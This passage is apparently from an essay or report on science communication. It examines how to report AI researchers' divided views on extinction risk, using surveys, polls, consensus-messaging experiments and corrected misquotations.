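Hiding expert disagreement makes even less sense for AI extinction risk. It only works while the audience doesn't find out, and prominent researchers already contradict one another about AI in public. Anyone told that experts agree AI will probably kill everyone could find a famous dissenter within minutes.

### Manufactured doubt

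Some communicators are nevertheless wary of admitting honest disagreement, because their opponents have exploited doubt. In 1969 an executive at the tobacco company Brown & Williamson wrote in a memo that "doubt is our product". The industry only had to persuade smokers that scientists were still arguing, not prove that cigarettes were safe. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz advised American Republicans to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate about global warming, because voters would change their views if they thought the science was settled. His reasoning was the same as that of the gateway belief model, but he used it to keep voters in doubt rather than to convince them that scientists agreed.

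Ding (2011) found that Americans who perceived less agreement among scientists were less certain that global warming was happening and less supportive of climate policy. The share of Americans who thought most scientists accepted global warming fell from 47% in 2008 to 39% in 2011, and organised opposition was only one possible cause of the fall.

A campaign can manufacture doubt without inventing any scientists. It can give a few real dissenters far more publicity than their numbers justify, present a researcher's routine caveat as a damaging admission, or recruit people with irrelevant qualifications. The Oregon petition against the climate consensus took the last approach. Fewer than a third of its signatories had PhDs, yet it was the most persuasive of several climate myths that researchers tested on 1,000 Americans, according to Logemann and colleagues.

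*The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (Van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 320 people in total. Participants read an expert's claim, followed by an objection from someone whose relevant expertise and vested interest varied. Trust in the expert and belief in the claim held up better when the objector lacked expertise, but participants outside the student sample largely ignored the objector's vested interest. Only about 26 people read each version in each experiment, so the experiments could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, the results suggest that pointing out a critic's lack of relevant expertise defends an expert's claim better than pointing out who pays the critic.

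The wariness is understandable in climate communication, where a large majority of specialists faces a small, well-publicised minority. It is poorly suited to AI extinction risk because the disagreement there is real, even though some companies and campaigners surely benefit from exaggerating the doubt or the danger. In the Forecasting Research Institute's study, the sceptics spent eight weeks studying the arguments and barely changed their minds. Calling such people merchants of doubt would be false and would encourage the public's habit of attributing disputes to bias.

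### What a communicator can do

The most obvious remedy is to explain why the experts disagree. Otherwise, people with little knowledge of a subject may assume incompetence, and many others will assume bias. Dieckmann and colleagues suggest briefly teaching people about complexity, randomness and the limits of knowledge, though they did not test this. The closest evidence is encouraging. In a 750-person study of earthquake forecasts described by Gustafson and Rice, people trusted scientists more when a risk estimate came with an explanation of its limitations. A smaller study found that people who see science as a continuing debate reacted better to uncertainty about climate change than those who expect absolute truths from it. But that study compared people who already held different views of science, so it doesn't show that a sentence or two can change someone's view.

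People question experts' competence when told that they disagree because of different methods, and suspect self-interest when the reason given is different values. Citing the complexity of the subject is safer, and for AI extinction, which has no precedent, it is also largely accurate. But some experts do have money or careers at stake, and a communicator who leaves that out takes a risk similar to the one taken by experts who hide a disagreement.

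It should also help to say what the experts do not dispute. In an experiment with 197 students on the supposed link between vaccines and autism, a cautious statement accompanied by the true weight of the evidence made readers think scientists were more certain and less divided. The vaccination studies in *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* found no sign that perceived consensus affects support. One message in those studies first admitted that public opinion was divided, then said that 97% of medical scientists considered COVID-19 vaccines safe. These studies concerned questions on which scientists overwhelmingly agree, so they are a weak guide to communicating about AI extinction risk, on which experts are split.

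A short message about AI extinction could combine the two remedies:

AI researchers disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Such an event has never happened, so past cases can't settle the question. But in a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority.

The middle sentence gives people an explanation for the disagreement other than bias or incompetence, and the last keeps them from concluding that the experts agree on nothing. However, 70% is a majority, not a consensus, so the message shouldn't say that nobody disputes the need for more safety research.

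## Deciding whether a consensus message suits AI extinction risk

The climate consensus message works best when a large majority of experts agree, the audience underestimates that agreement, the claim is a clear statement of fact, and the audience finds the experts credible. AI extinction risk does not meet some of these conditions. The most important one to check is whether the audience underestimates the experts' concern, because that determines whether an accurate message would raise or lower the audience's own concern.

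### Majority, clarity and credibility

No large majority of AI researchers thinks extinction is likely. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, a majority (51%) gave extinction or a similarly bad outcome at least a 10% chance under only one of the four question wordings. That majority depends too much on the wording to support a consensus campaign.

The claim is also less clear than the one about climate. A scientist can accept or reject the statement that humans are causing global warming. On extinction, experts give probabilities, so anyone who wants a headcount must choose a cut-off. The share of "worried" experts would be much larger with a cut-off of 1% than with one of 10%, and much smaller with one of 50%. Claims about what experts recommend avoid this problem, because an expert either wants more safety research or doesn't. But recommendations depend on priorities as well as facts,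 so a listener can accept everything the experts know and still disagree with what they recommend.

Credibility depends on which experts the message cites. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, a Pew Research Center report (McClain, Kennedy et al., 2025), found that 59% of American adults had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, so a message that relies on company researchers would start at a disadvantage. The main survey of conference authors has a different problem because its organisers have links to effective altruism. One critic told Scientific American that the movement's reputation was deteriorating and that a backlash was coming. Grace conceded that such criticism is "probably hard to head off", though she has also written at length on the arguments against expecting extinction. Having pollsters without such links repeat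 the survey would help more than defending the original.

### Is the public already more worried than the experts?

Americans' average guess about the climate consensus was about 30 percentage points too low, so learning the true figure raised most people's estimates. On AI, the public seems to be more worried than the experts. McClain and colleagues asked 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts the same questions between August and October 2024.

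| Answer | AI experts | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 15% | 51% |
| More excited than concerned | 47% | 11% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Extremely or very concerned about job losses | 25% | 56% |
| Extremely or very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI | 70% | 66% |
| More concerned about too little regulation than too much | 56% | About 60% |
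| Little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 55% | 59% |

The experts were authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, including some conferences on business, policy or ethics. Their answers represent only the people who responded. The two groups disagree sharply about whether AI will be good for the country but hardly at all about regulation or companies. None of these questions mentions extinction, so the table doesn't show how the groups' views on it compare.

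Polls from autumn 2026 are more relevant. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) breaks this down into 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. The question was about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so somebody who put the chance at only 2% could honestly answer "somewhat concerned", and so could most AI researchers. The 38% who were very concerned is therefore a better guide to how many people are seriously worried.

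Other September polls had similar results. Most Americans worry that AI will act on its own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, and about eight in ten want the government to make human control of AI a priority, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The worry is also becoming more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. If the gap keeps growing, a message about AI experts could meet some of the resistance that climate messages meet, although the division over AI is much smaller so far.

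The pace of AI development is one of the few topics on which pollsters have asked the public and AI researchers similar questions. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) collects four polls from September and October in which 55% to 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or should slow down or stop. Quinnipiac got 77% when it offered the option to stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated". About a week earlier, CBS News got 55% when it offered the same choices without giving a reason. More than half of the AI researchers in the 2026 survey that Sandle reports also favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, so the two groups may now differ little on pace.

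People may also worry about extinction only when a pollster brings it up. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) describes existential risk as a minor concern for most people compared with concrete problems such as losing a job. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said that Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans.

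### Comparing the probabilities

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,407 American adults in June 2023 to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the answers to match the population, it estimated a median of 15% and a mean of 26%. AI researchers surveyed four months later gave a median of 5%, although their question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no deadline, which should both have raised their answers. If the answers are taken at face value, the typical American thought extinction at least three times as likely as the typical AI researcher did.

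There are good reasons not to take the 15% figure at face value. The most common answer was about 1%, and an estimated 13% of Americans would answer exactly zero. In an earlier poll by the same organisation, which offered verbal answers instead of a percentage, an estimated 66% of adults called extinction from AI "not at all likely". The typical American is unlikely to have moved from that view to a considered estimate of 15% in a few months. The participants also came from an online pool that people sign up for. Roser leaves such polls out of his comparison because they can be badly biased, though statistical adjustment reduces the bias.

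The public seems more worried than experts about AI in general, and probably gives a higher probability of extinction when asked for a percentage, but it does not expect more of every kind of harm. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked about smaller AI disasters by 2050, the public gave a much lower probability than the experts did.

These polls all measure people's own worry, but a consensus message is meant to change what people think experts believe. No poll appears to have asked the public what share of AI experts are worried about extinction. People could be worried because they have heard famous researchers warn about it, in which case they may overestimate how many researchers agree. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* cites a similar argument, that experts' public statements have made people more aware of existential risk. Alternatively,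 people could be worried partly because they think AI experts are mostly enthusiasts who dismiss the danger.

The effect of a consensus message depends on what people already think experts believe. In 2023, 47% of AI researchers gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or permanent disempowerment. Someone who had guessed that 20% of researchers did so would learn that experts are more worried than they thought, while someone who had guessed 80% would learn that experts are less worried. Nobody knows whether more people underestimate or overestimate this share, but one extra question on a national survey would be enough to find out.

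### What an accurate 5% could do

The best-known figure for AI researchers' views on extinction risk is a probability, so people can compare it directly with their own estimate. Suppose everyone who hears an expert figure moves a fifth of the way towards it. A person who starts at 15% and hears "5%" ends at 15 − (0.2 × 10) = 13%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the survey behind the 5% figure also produced a mean of 16.2%, which a communicator could truthfully use instead.

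| Starting estimate | After hearing that the median is 5% | After hearing that the average is 16% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8% | 4.0% |
| 15% | 13.0% | 15.2% |
| 50% | 41.0% | 43.2% |
| 26% (mean for US adults in 2023) | 21.8% | 24.0% |

Under this assumption, either message would lower the public's average estimate. The 5% message would lower the estimates of at least half the population and raise only those of people who start below 5%.

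Lowering people's average estimate of the risk doesn't necessarily reduce support for precautions. If people want action whenever they think the risk is at least 2%, the 5% message wins over those who started between 1.25% and 2% and loses nobody. With a threshold of 10%, it loses those who started between 10% and 11.25% and wins over nobody. Many people also have no firm number in mind. Someone who thinks of killer AI as science fiction, but types "15" into a survey because it seems like a smallish number, might be shocked to learn that a typical researcher sees a one-in-twenty chance.

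AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey of researchers, has come closest to testing this. Its *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports four small polls of about 570 Americans in total, 500 of them in the largest. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI would cause extinction or substantially disempower humanity, read one of eleven arguments, and estimated it again. The average starting estimate was 24% and the median was 11%.

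In the largest poll, 20% of people raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. The average rose by about 1.3 points. The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* supports that argument with median estimates of "0.4% to 5%" among groups of experts, which a reader commenting on the results quoted as 5%. In the discussion of *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument*, another reader suggested that most people had started above 5%, so the expert figure led them to lower their estimates.

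That explanation fits the calculation, but the evidence for it is weak. With 500 people and eleven arguments, only about 45 people read each argument. One of the eleven was a dummy argument that AI might contribute a great deal to music production, and it raised estimates more than two of the real arguments did. AI Impacts itself calls the exercise small and scrappy. A proper test would give random groups different expert figures, such as 5% and 16%, and check whether the change in people's estimates depends on their initial estimates.

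In an earlier round of the same polling, AI Impacts printed counterarguments below each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. When it removed the counterarguments in later rounds, estimates rose overall. Forty people are too few to measure the effect, and the rounds were separate polls, so people were not randomly assigned to see the counterarguments. Still, the results suggest that mentioning sceptics, as an honest message usually must, may reduce concern even if the message's main point is that many experts are worried.

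None of this justifies hiding the 5% figure. As Field points out, undue alarm does harm, as does undue scepticism. If people overestimate the risk researchers see, an accurate figure should lower their estimate. But a campaigner who expects the figure to alarm people should know that it may reassure them instead.

### The nearest experiments

No experiment appears to have tested a consensus message about AI extinction risk. An American experiment on nuclear power is the closest parallel in one respect, because its message reported a moderate majority in favour of a policy. That is much more like the 70% of AI researchers who wanted safety research prioritised more than it is like the 97% consensus on climate.

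The researchers recruited 1,634 people online, 55% of them Democrats and 45% Republicans. Each participant guessed what percentage of a group supported expanding nuclear energy, saw the actual figure, and guessed again. For 687 people the group was scientists, and the figure was 65%. The rest saw a figure for their own party or the other one. People who saw the scientists' figure raised their guesses by about 9 points more than the others did. This effect shrank by about 1.2 points for each step toward the conservative end of a seven-point scale from very liberal to very conservative.

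In the main analysis, people whose estimates of scientific support rose had less trust and interest in science and a less favourable view of nuclear power. The researchers suggest that people felt bad when they learned how far their own views were from scientists'. If so, a 70% message about AI safety research might backfire too.

But the design can't support that conclusion. Someone who guessed 20% and then repeated the 65% gained 45 points, while someone who had guessed 65% from the start gained nothing. The first person probably liked nuclear power less before the experiment began, since people tend to assume that experts share their opinions. The researchers measured attitudes only after the message, so bigger gains would go with less favourable attitudes even if the message changed nobody's attitude. Another of their analyses found an association in the opposite direction. Everyone in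 the experiment received a message, so it can't show whether the 65% helped or harmed compared with no message.

The more useful result here is that people who saw their own party's figure raised their guesses by about 7 points less than people who saw the other party's. The researchers expected the opposite and compare the result to a backfire. But only 39% of Democrats favoured nuclear power in a 2022 poll, so some Democrats may have learned that their party supported it less than they had thought. An accurate figure lowers the estimates of people who guessed too high, and a figure for AI experts could do the same.

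The other close parallel is about AI, but it involves hope rather than fear. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two preregistered experiments on AI that benefits society. The consensus messages raised perceived consensus. Higher perceived consensus was linked to more favourable beliefs about AI and more hope, and through these to more support for AI research and more willingness to raise awareness of it.

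The message worked more through beliefs among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and more through hope among people who were confident that they do. This suggests that agreement among experts can affect how people think about AI as well as climate. But the reported effects on support are indirect, so they raise the same doubt about causation as the gateway belief model. A message about extinction would also have to work through worry, and the climate experiments found only a very small effect on worry. People who learn that AI experts disagree about extinction may become less confident that those experts can solve the problem together, and we can't tell from either experiment what would happen then.

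*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, the March 2026 survey of a Harvard audience, tested the effect of hearing arguments rather than being told that experts agree. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then spent 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

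The median overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. The mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 respondents did not change their answer. Among those who had heard only a little about the subject, estimates rose by 12 points on average. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. There was no comparison group, about half of the audience is missing from the results, and Soares and Kestin wrote up the survey themselves. People may also feel some pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard, even in an anonymous poll.

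The event suggests that an hour of arguments about the risk can raise concern among newcomers, at least those interested enough to attend. Hearing only the researchers' 5% estimate might have lowered the same audience's concern.

### Which claims could carry a consensus message

An honest consensus message needs a claim that each expert could accept or reject, and a majority that would remain after allowing for reasonable doubts about the survey. A simple check is to assume, as for the 47% earlier, that experts who agree were twice as likely to respond. If a share *s* of respondents agreed, the true share is then *s* / (2 − *s*), which is above half only if *s* is above two thirds. This test is strict, because the evidence on the 2023 survey suggests a smaller bias. But a real consensus should pass it easily, since a survey result of 97% would fall only to 94%.

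| Claim | Who and when | Share of respondents | Share after the check | Suitable for a consensus message? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI spreading false information deserves substantial or extreme concern | AI researchers, 2023 | 86% | 75% | Yes, though it isn't about extinction |
| AI safety research should have a higher priority | AI researchers, 2023 | 70% | 54% | Yes, as "most" |
| Too little regulation is a bigger concern than too much | US AI experts, 2024 | 56% | 39% | No |
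| Companies can't be relied on to develop AI responsibly | US AI experts, 2024 | 55% | 38% | No |
| The chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment is at least 10% | AI researchers, 2023 | 47% | 31% | No |

The majority should also hold across the main groups of experts. The claim about companies fails this test too, because 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in them but only 39% of private-sector experts did. A communicator could report a majority or a minority by choosing which group to count. When Landrum and colleagues asked the public what share of scientists makes a consensus, the average answer was 62%, which is higher than 55% or 56%.

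The best remaining candidate connected with extinction is the finding that 70% of researchers wanted safety research to have more priority. The message should say "most AI researchers surveyed in 2023" rather than "consensus", which would suggest more agreement than there is. It may not change many minds, because 86% of Americans already supported independent safety standards for AI companies in the September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll. It would be most useful for an audience that believes AI researchers dismiss safety.

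The reassuring message "Most AI researchers think AI probably won't cause human extinction" passes the same test. The mean answer to the 2023 extinction question was 16.2%. If a third of the researchers had answered 50% or more, the mean would have been at least 16.7%, so more than two thirds must have put the probability below 50%. This message is therefore better supported as a statement of consensus than any of the alarming ones. But it is misleading on its own, because many listeners would take "probably won't" to mean that there is little to worry about. Anyone who uses it should give the median in the same sentence.

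## Reporting that a minority of experts is alarmed

Experts disagree about how likely extinction is, but a communicator can still report that some of them are very worried. Whether the alarmed AI researchers are a minority depends on the threshold for counting as alarmed, as with any headcount based on probabilities.

### Choosing the threshold

In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, which was smaller than its 2023 one, the share of respondents who count as alarmed depends heavily on the threshold. The general question, about the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, received 559 answers, with a median of 5%. Grace (2022) reports in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* that 48% put the chance at 10% or more and 25% put it at 0%. Sundin counts 50 people, or 9%, who put it at 50% or more, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*.

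| Chance given to an extremely bad outcome | Share of researchers in 2022 | Share in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0% | 75% | – |
| At least 5% | More than half | 58% |
| At least 10% | 48% | 38% |
| At least 50% | 9% | 12% at most |

The last figure for 2023 is an upper limit calculated from the mean. If everyone had given the lowest answer in their band (0%, 5% or 10%), the mean would have been 4.8%. The actual mean was 9%, and each 1% of researchers who said 50% instead of 10% would add 0.4 percentage points to it. Allowing for rounding, no more than about 12% can have said 50% or higher. On the 2023 question asking directly about extinction or permanent disempowerment, Kauk's figures imply that about one in twenty researchers gave 70% or more.

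So if researchers count as alarmed when they give an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, a majority are alarmed. With a threshold of 10%, a minority are, and with 50%, about one in eleven. None of these thresholds is the correct one, because respondents gave probabilities and alarm is a feeling. In 2023, 55% of the researchers whom Grace and colleagues asked said that people's concerns about future AI risks came "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" from misunderstanding AI research. Since 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, at least one in eight probably held both views. It would be odd to call those people alarmed or to say they see no danger. A reporter can avoid the problem by stating the threshold and leaving out the word "alarmed".

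Here are five sentences that someone might write about the 2022 answers:

| Sentence | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "48% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance." | True | It gives the share and the threshold. |
| "52% of the researchers gave an extremely bad outcome less than a 10% chance." | True | It is the same fact from the other side. |
| "Fewer than one in ten AI researchers are alarmed about AI." | Misleading | It uses a threshold of 50% without saying so. |
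| "Three quarters of AI researchers say AI could cause human extinction." | Misleading | They gave more than 0%, which may be a tiny chance, and extinction was only an example of the outcome. |
| "5% of AI researchers think AI will turn out extremely badly." | False | The 5% is the probability that the median researcher gave. It isn't a share of researchers. |

The correct wording is "The median researcher gave an extremely bad outcome a 5% chance." It is easy to misreport this as "5% of researchers are worried," which is a serious error because it implies that the other 95% aren't.

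The two true sentences would probably leave readers with quite different impressions, even though each can be worked out from the other. A fair report therefore gives both the share of experts who are alarmed and the share who are not.

### How people have misquoted the surveys

The best-known misquotation comes from "The AI Dilemma", a 2023 talk by the technology critic Tristan Harris. Harris's website said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of humans going extinct because they could not control AI. The physicist Max Tegmark repeated the claim in *Time* without mentioning control, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in the *New York Times* that more than 700 top academics had answered the question. Of the 738 people who took the 2022 survey, only 162 answered this question, and 81 of those gave at least 10%.

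Sundin calls the claim wrong, mainly because the 162 people who answered were only 4% of the 4,271 invited. This objection is mistaken because, as Grace explains, only a random part of the sample saw the question. The response rate for the whole survey was 17%. A group of 162 does give a less precise result, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. But when 661 researchers answered the same question in 2023, 51% gave at least 10%, so "half" has held up well.

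Sundin is on firmer ground in pointing out that there were two extinction questions and that campaigners quoted the one with the higher median (10%, against 5% for the other). The more serious error is in the outcome. The question covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and both Harris and Tegmark reduced this to extinction. Tegmark's other omission matters less, because it only makes the claim broader. A corrected sentence would read:

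In a 2022 survey of authors at two AI conferences, half of the 162 people who answered gave at least a 10% chance that human inability to control advanced AI will cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity.

Reports on the 2023 survey contain smaller errors, and several of these make researchers sound less worried than they were. The science news site IFLScience gave 5% as the mean answer to the question about extinction or disempowerment, but 5% was the median. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports a mean of 16.2%. The technology site Gizmodo wrote that roughly half of the optimists gave a "non-zero" chance to the worst outcomes, when 48% of them had given at least 5%. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) also used "non-zero" for warnings that included Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within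 a decade, which is accurate but would also describe a chance of one in a billion.

The Washington Examiner's *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* (2024) was more accurate. The article correctly says that a majority of researchers gave extinction a chance of 5% or more, and that this assumed AI more capable than people. Its headline doesn't mention that this was a majority, so the figure looks like a joint conclusion by researchers.

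An accurate sentence can also fail to support the argument around it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports the 38% almost perfectly, including the threshold, the outcome and the assumption about future AI. But it cites the figure as evidence of "a broad consensus in the field" that the threat is significant, and 38% is not a majority. The 70% who wanted safety research to have higher priority would have been better evidence.

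One table in the paper by Grace and colleagues probably contains an error and could easily lead to the next misquotation. According to the table, 71% of the 1,113 researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the 621 who had thought little about it. Those two groups would contain about 1,000 worried people. But only 38% of all 2,704 respondents, or about 1,030, were that worried, which leaves around 30 among the 970 or so with a moderate interest. Researchers with a moderate interest can hardly have been ten times less likely to be worried than those who had barely considered the subject, so nobody should quote the 71%.

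### Why a minority's alarm can matter

The majority is usually a better guide than a minority, so reporting a minority's view at length needs some justification. The usual one is that a small chance of an enormous loss can outweigh a large chance of a modest one.

Suppose that 10% of experts put the chance of a disaster at 20%, while the other 90% put it at 0.1%. A listener who can't tell which experts are right might give each one's estimate equal weight. The listener's estimate is then (0.1 × 20%) + (0.9 × 0.1%), or about 2.1%, and nearly all of it comes from the minority. Suppose also that a precaution would remove a tenth of the risk. The table shows how many lives it would save on average.

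| Disaster | Lives saved if only the majority counts | Lives saved if everyone counts |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction (8 billion deaths) | 800,000 | 16.7 million |
| An industrial accident (1,000 deaths) | 0.1 | 2 |

A government could spend the money on hospitals instead. If that would save 100,000 lives, it is a better choice than the precaution against the accident but a worse one than the precaution against extinction, in both columns. If it would save 5 million, the precaution against extinction is the better choice only if the minority's estimate is counted. The minority's alarm therefore matters mainly for expensive precautions against extreme harms, since the majority's own estimate is enough to justify the cheap ones.

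The result depends heavily on how much weight the listener gives the minority's view. If that weight is 1% instead of 10%, the combined estimate falls to about 0.3% and the precaution saves 2.4 million lives, fewer than the hospitals would. The share of experts who hold a view is a crude measure of how much weight to give it.

### The aeroplane analogy

Campaigners often make the same argument by asking whether you would board a plane if half of the engineers who built it said it had a 10% chance of crashing. Axios uses a newer version, in which Boeing's head of safety says before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

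The analogy is persuasive because of aviation's safety record. Commercial jets have a fatal accident roughly once in several million flights, a rate engineers know because there have been so many flights. An engineer who gave a plane a 10% chance of crashing would presumably have found a specific fault, such as a cracked wing. Survey answers about AI extinction are opinions, and there is no measured failure rate to check them against. Most of the researchers surveyed also work on other parts of AI, so they are more like aeronautical engineers in general than like the team that built this plane.

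Sundin objects to the plane analogy because there is no plane, or even a blueprint for one. In 2023 he compared asking AI researchers about extinction to asking the Wright brothers about the dangers of a jumbo jet. This was a fair criticism of precise numbers, but not knowing how a technology will work is little reason for comfort. The objection is also dated, since Axios describes great leaps in the past year in how independently AI systems can act and how much they speed up AI research. The Boeing version of the analogy avoids the objection because it is about aircraft that don't exist yet.

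The analogy with a plane passenger also misrepresents the choice. Someone who refuses to fly loses a holiday, while a world that gives up advanced AI might lose medicines that would have saved many lives. But a nervous passenger can avoid the risk by staying at home, which is impossible when the risk is human extinction. A closer comparison would be an untested aircraft that will carry everyone and whose designers disagree about whether it is safe. Most people would want it tested before takeoff, but they couldn't work out the chance of a crash by polling the designers.

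### Why not heed every fringe?

If predicting an extreme harm is enough to deserve attention, any alarmed group can qualify by predicting the end of the world. Suppose someone is certain that a new telescope will kill everyone. A listener who gives that view a one-in-a-million chance of being right should expect cancelling the telescope to save 8,000 lives. But someone else could claim that cancelling it will kill everyone, and the same arithmetic would support building it.

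People usually say that a minority of experts deserves attention if it is large, has relevant skills, reached its view independently, gives good reasons, or asks for little. Two past warnings offer a rough test of these criteria.

In 1925 a few American public health scientists warned that adding lead to petrol would slowly poison the public. They included Alice Hamilton, the country's leading authority on lead poisoning at work, and the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson. A government committee found no good grounds for a ban, and the fuel spread around the world. The scientists were right, and the United States began to phase out leaded petrol in the 1970s.

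In 2008 a handful of critics went to court to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they feared it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. One of them was Otto Rössler, a chemist known for his work on chaos theory. The collider has since run for years, and this has not happened.

| Test | Leaded petrol | The collider |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the minority | Small | Very small |
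| Relevant skill | Strong | Weak, as few were particle physicists |
| Independence | Fairly good: different universities, no ties to the industry | Doubtful: they relied on much the same scenarios |
| Reasons | Lead was a known poison, and workers making the additive had died | Physicists had a good answer: cosmic rays cause similar collisions naturally |
| Cost of precaution | Moderate, as other additives existed | High: giving up a completed machine that cost billions |

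Size was the least useful test, since both groups would have been dismissed as too small. The best ways to tell them apart were their members' skill and their reasons, particularly whether the majority could answer the minority's argument. The stakes affect how sure a government needs to be before it acts, but not who is right.

Two cases chosen with hindsight can't prove much, and other cases fit less neatly. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. He was a respected scientist, had plenty of support and gave detailed reasons, but famine on that scale never came. The tests are more useful for ruling out cranks than for identifying which minorities are right.

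Researchers who see a high risk from AI would pass the screening. They far outnumber either group in the table, many have relevant technical skills, and the sceptics who studied their arguments for eight weeks found no answer that satisfied them. The worried researchers are weakest on independence, because many of them have read the same authors and belong to the same circles. Passing the screening justifies reporting their view and the reasons for it, but not presenting their probabilities as correct.

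### How people read a divided result

Readers can easily confuse the two percentages in a sentence such as "38% gave at least a 10% chance," which mean different things. Writing the first as a count helps keep them apart: "Of every 100 researchers, 38 gave at least a 10% chance." No experiment appears to have compared ways of showing divided opinion about AI extinction risk, so the best evidence comes from other subjects.

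Counts can make a risk feel larger than percentages do. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000) asked forensic clinicians whether they would discharge a psychiatric patient. 41% refused when an expert had said that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, but only 21% refused when the expert had said that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so, probably because counts bring actual violent people to mind. Large counts can also distract people from the total. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), people rated a disease that killed 1,286 out of 10,000 as more dangerous than one that killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second was nearly twice as deadly. Describing the 38% as "more than a thousand AI researchers" is accurate, but it would probably have a similar effect on readers who weren't told that 2,704 had answered.

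An icon array shows a hundred small figures and colours some of them, so readers see the part and the total together. Garcia-Retamero, Galesic and Gigerenzer (2010) found that such arrays made people less likely to ignore the total when judging medical treatments. For the 2023 survey, an array could use three colours: 42 figures for the researchers who gave less than 5%, 20 for those who gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38 for those who gave 10% or more.

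A chart of the full distribution lets readers choose their own threshold. Grace (2023), in *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?*, orders every respondent to the 2022 survey by the probability they gave to the worst outcome. Readers can see both the many people near zero and the smaller group with very high answers. Each person appears as a column divided among five outcomes, which takes some time to understand, so the chart suits an article better than a headline.

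Small panels are the riskiest format. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) is part of a series in which editors put a question to five experts. If 38% of all experts would say yes, five picked at random would produce a majority for yes 28% of the time and no yes answers 9% of the time. Editors also don't pick at random. Five essays are a good way to present reasons, but the tally at the top is very weak evidence of what the field thinks.

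A minority can also influence people for reasons unrelated to its size. In an experiment by Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969), groups of six people named the colour of blue slides, and two members of each group were actors who called them green. The real participants answered green about 8% of the time when the actors always did, but only about 1% of the time when the actors did so in two thirds of their answers. Wood and colleagues (1994) later reviewed such experiments and found that minorities change what people think in private more than what they will say in public.

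These were mostly small groups in laboratories, so the results may not apply to someone reading a news story. If they do, worried researchers would have more influence by repeating one well-defined claim than by moving between 5%, 10% and 50%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that estimates rose after one alarmed speaker's talk. However, the speaker was hardly in a minority, because 57% of the audience members in the analysis had put the risk at 40% or more before the talk began.

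### A template

A sentence about a worried minority should let the reader see who answered, how many of them passed which threshold, what outcome they had in mind, and when they said so. It should also say what the others think, because readers may otherwise assume that the rest see no risk at all. This form covers everything:

In [date], [share] of [number and kind of experts] put the chance of [outcome, with any condition or deadline] at [threshold] or higher. Of the rest, [what they answered].

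For the general question in the 2023 survey, it becomes:

In an October 2023 survey of 2,704 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, 38% gave at least a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at every task would be extremely bad for humanity in the long run, for example by causing extinction. Of the rest, about a third gave at least a 5% chance, and the others gave less than 5%.

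## Stating agreement on seriousness when probabilities differ

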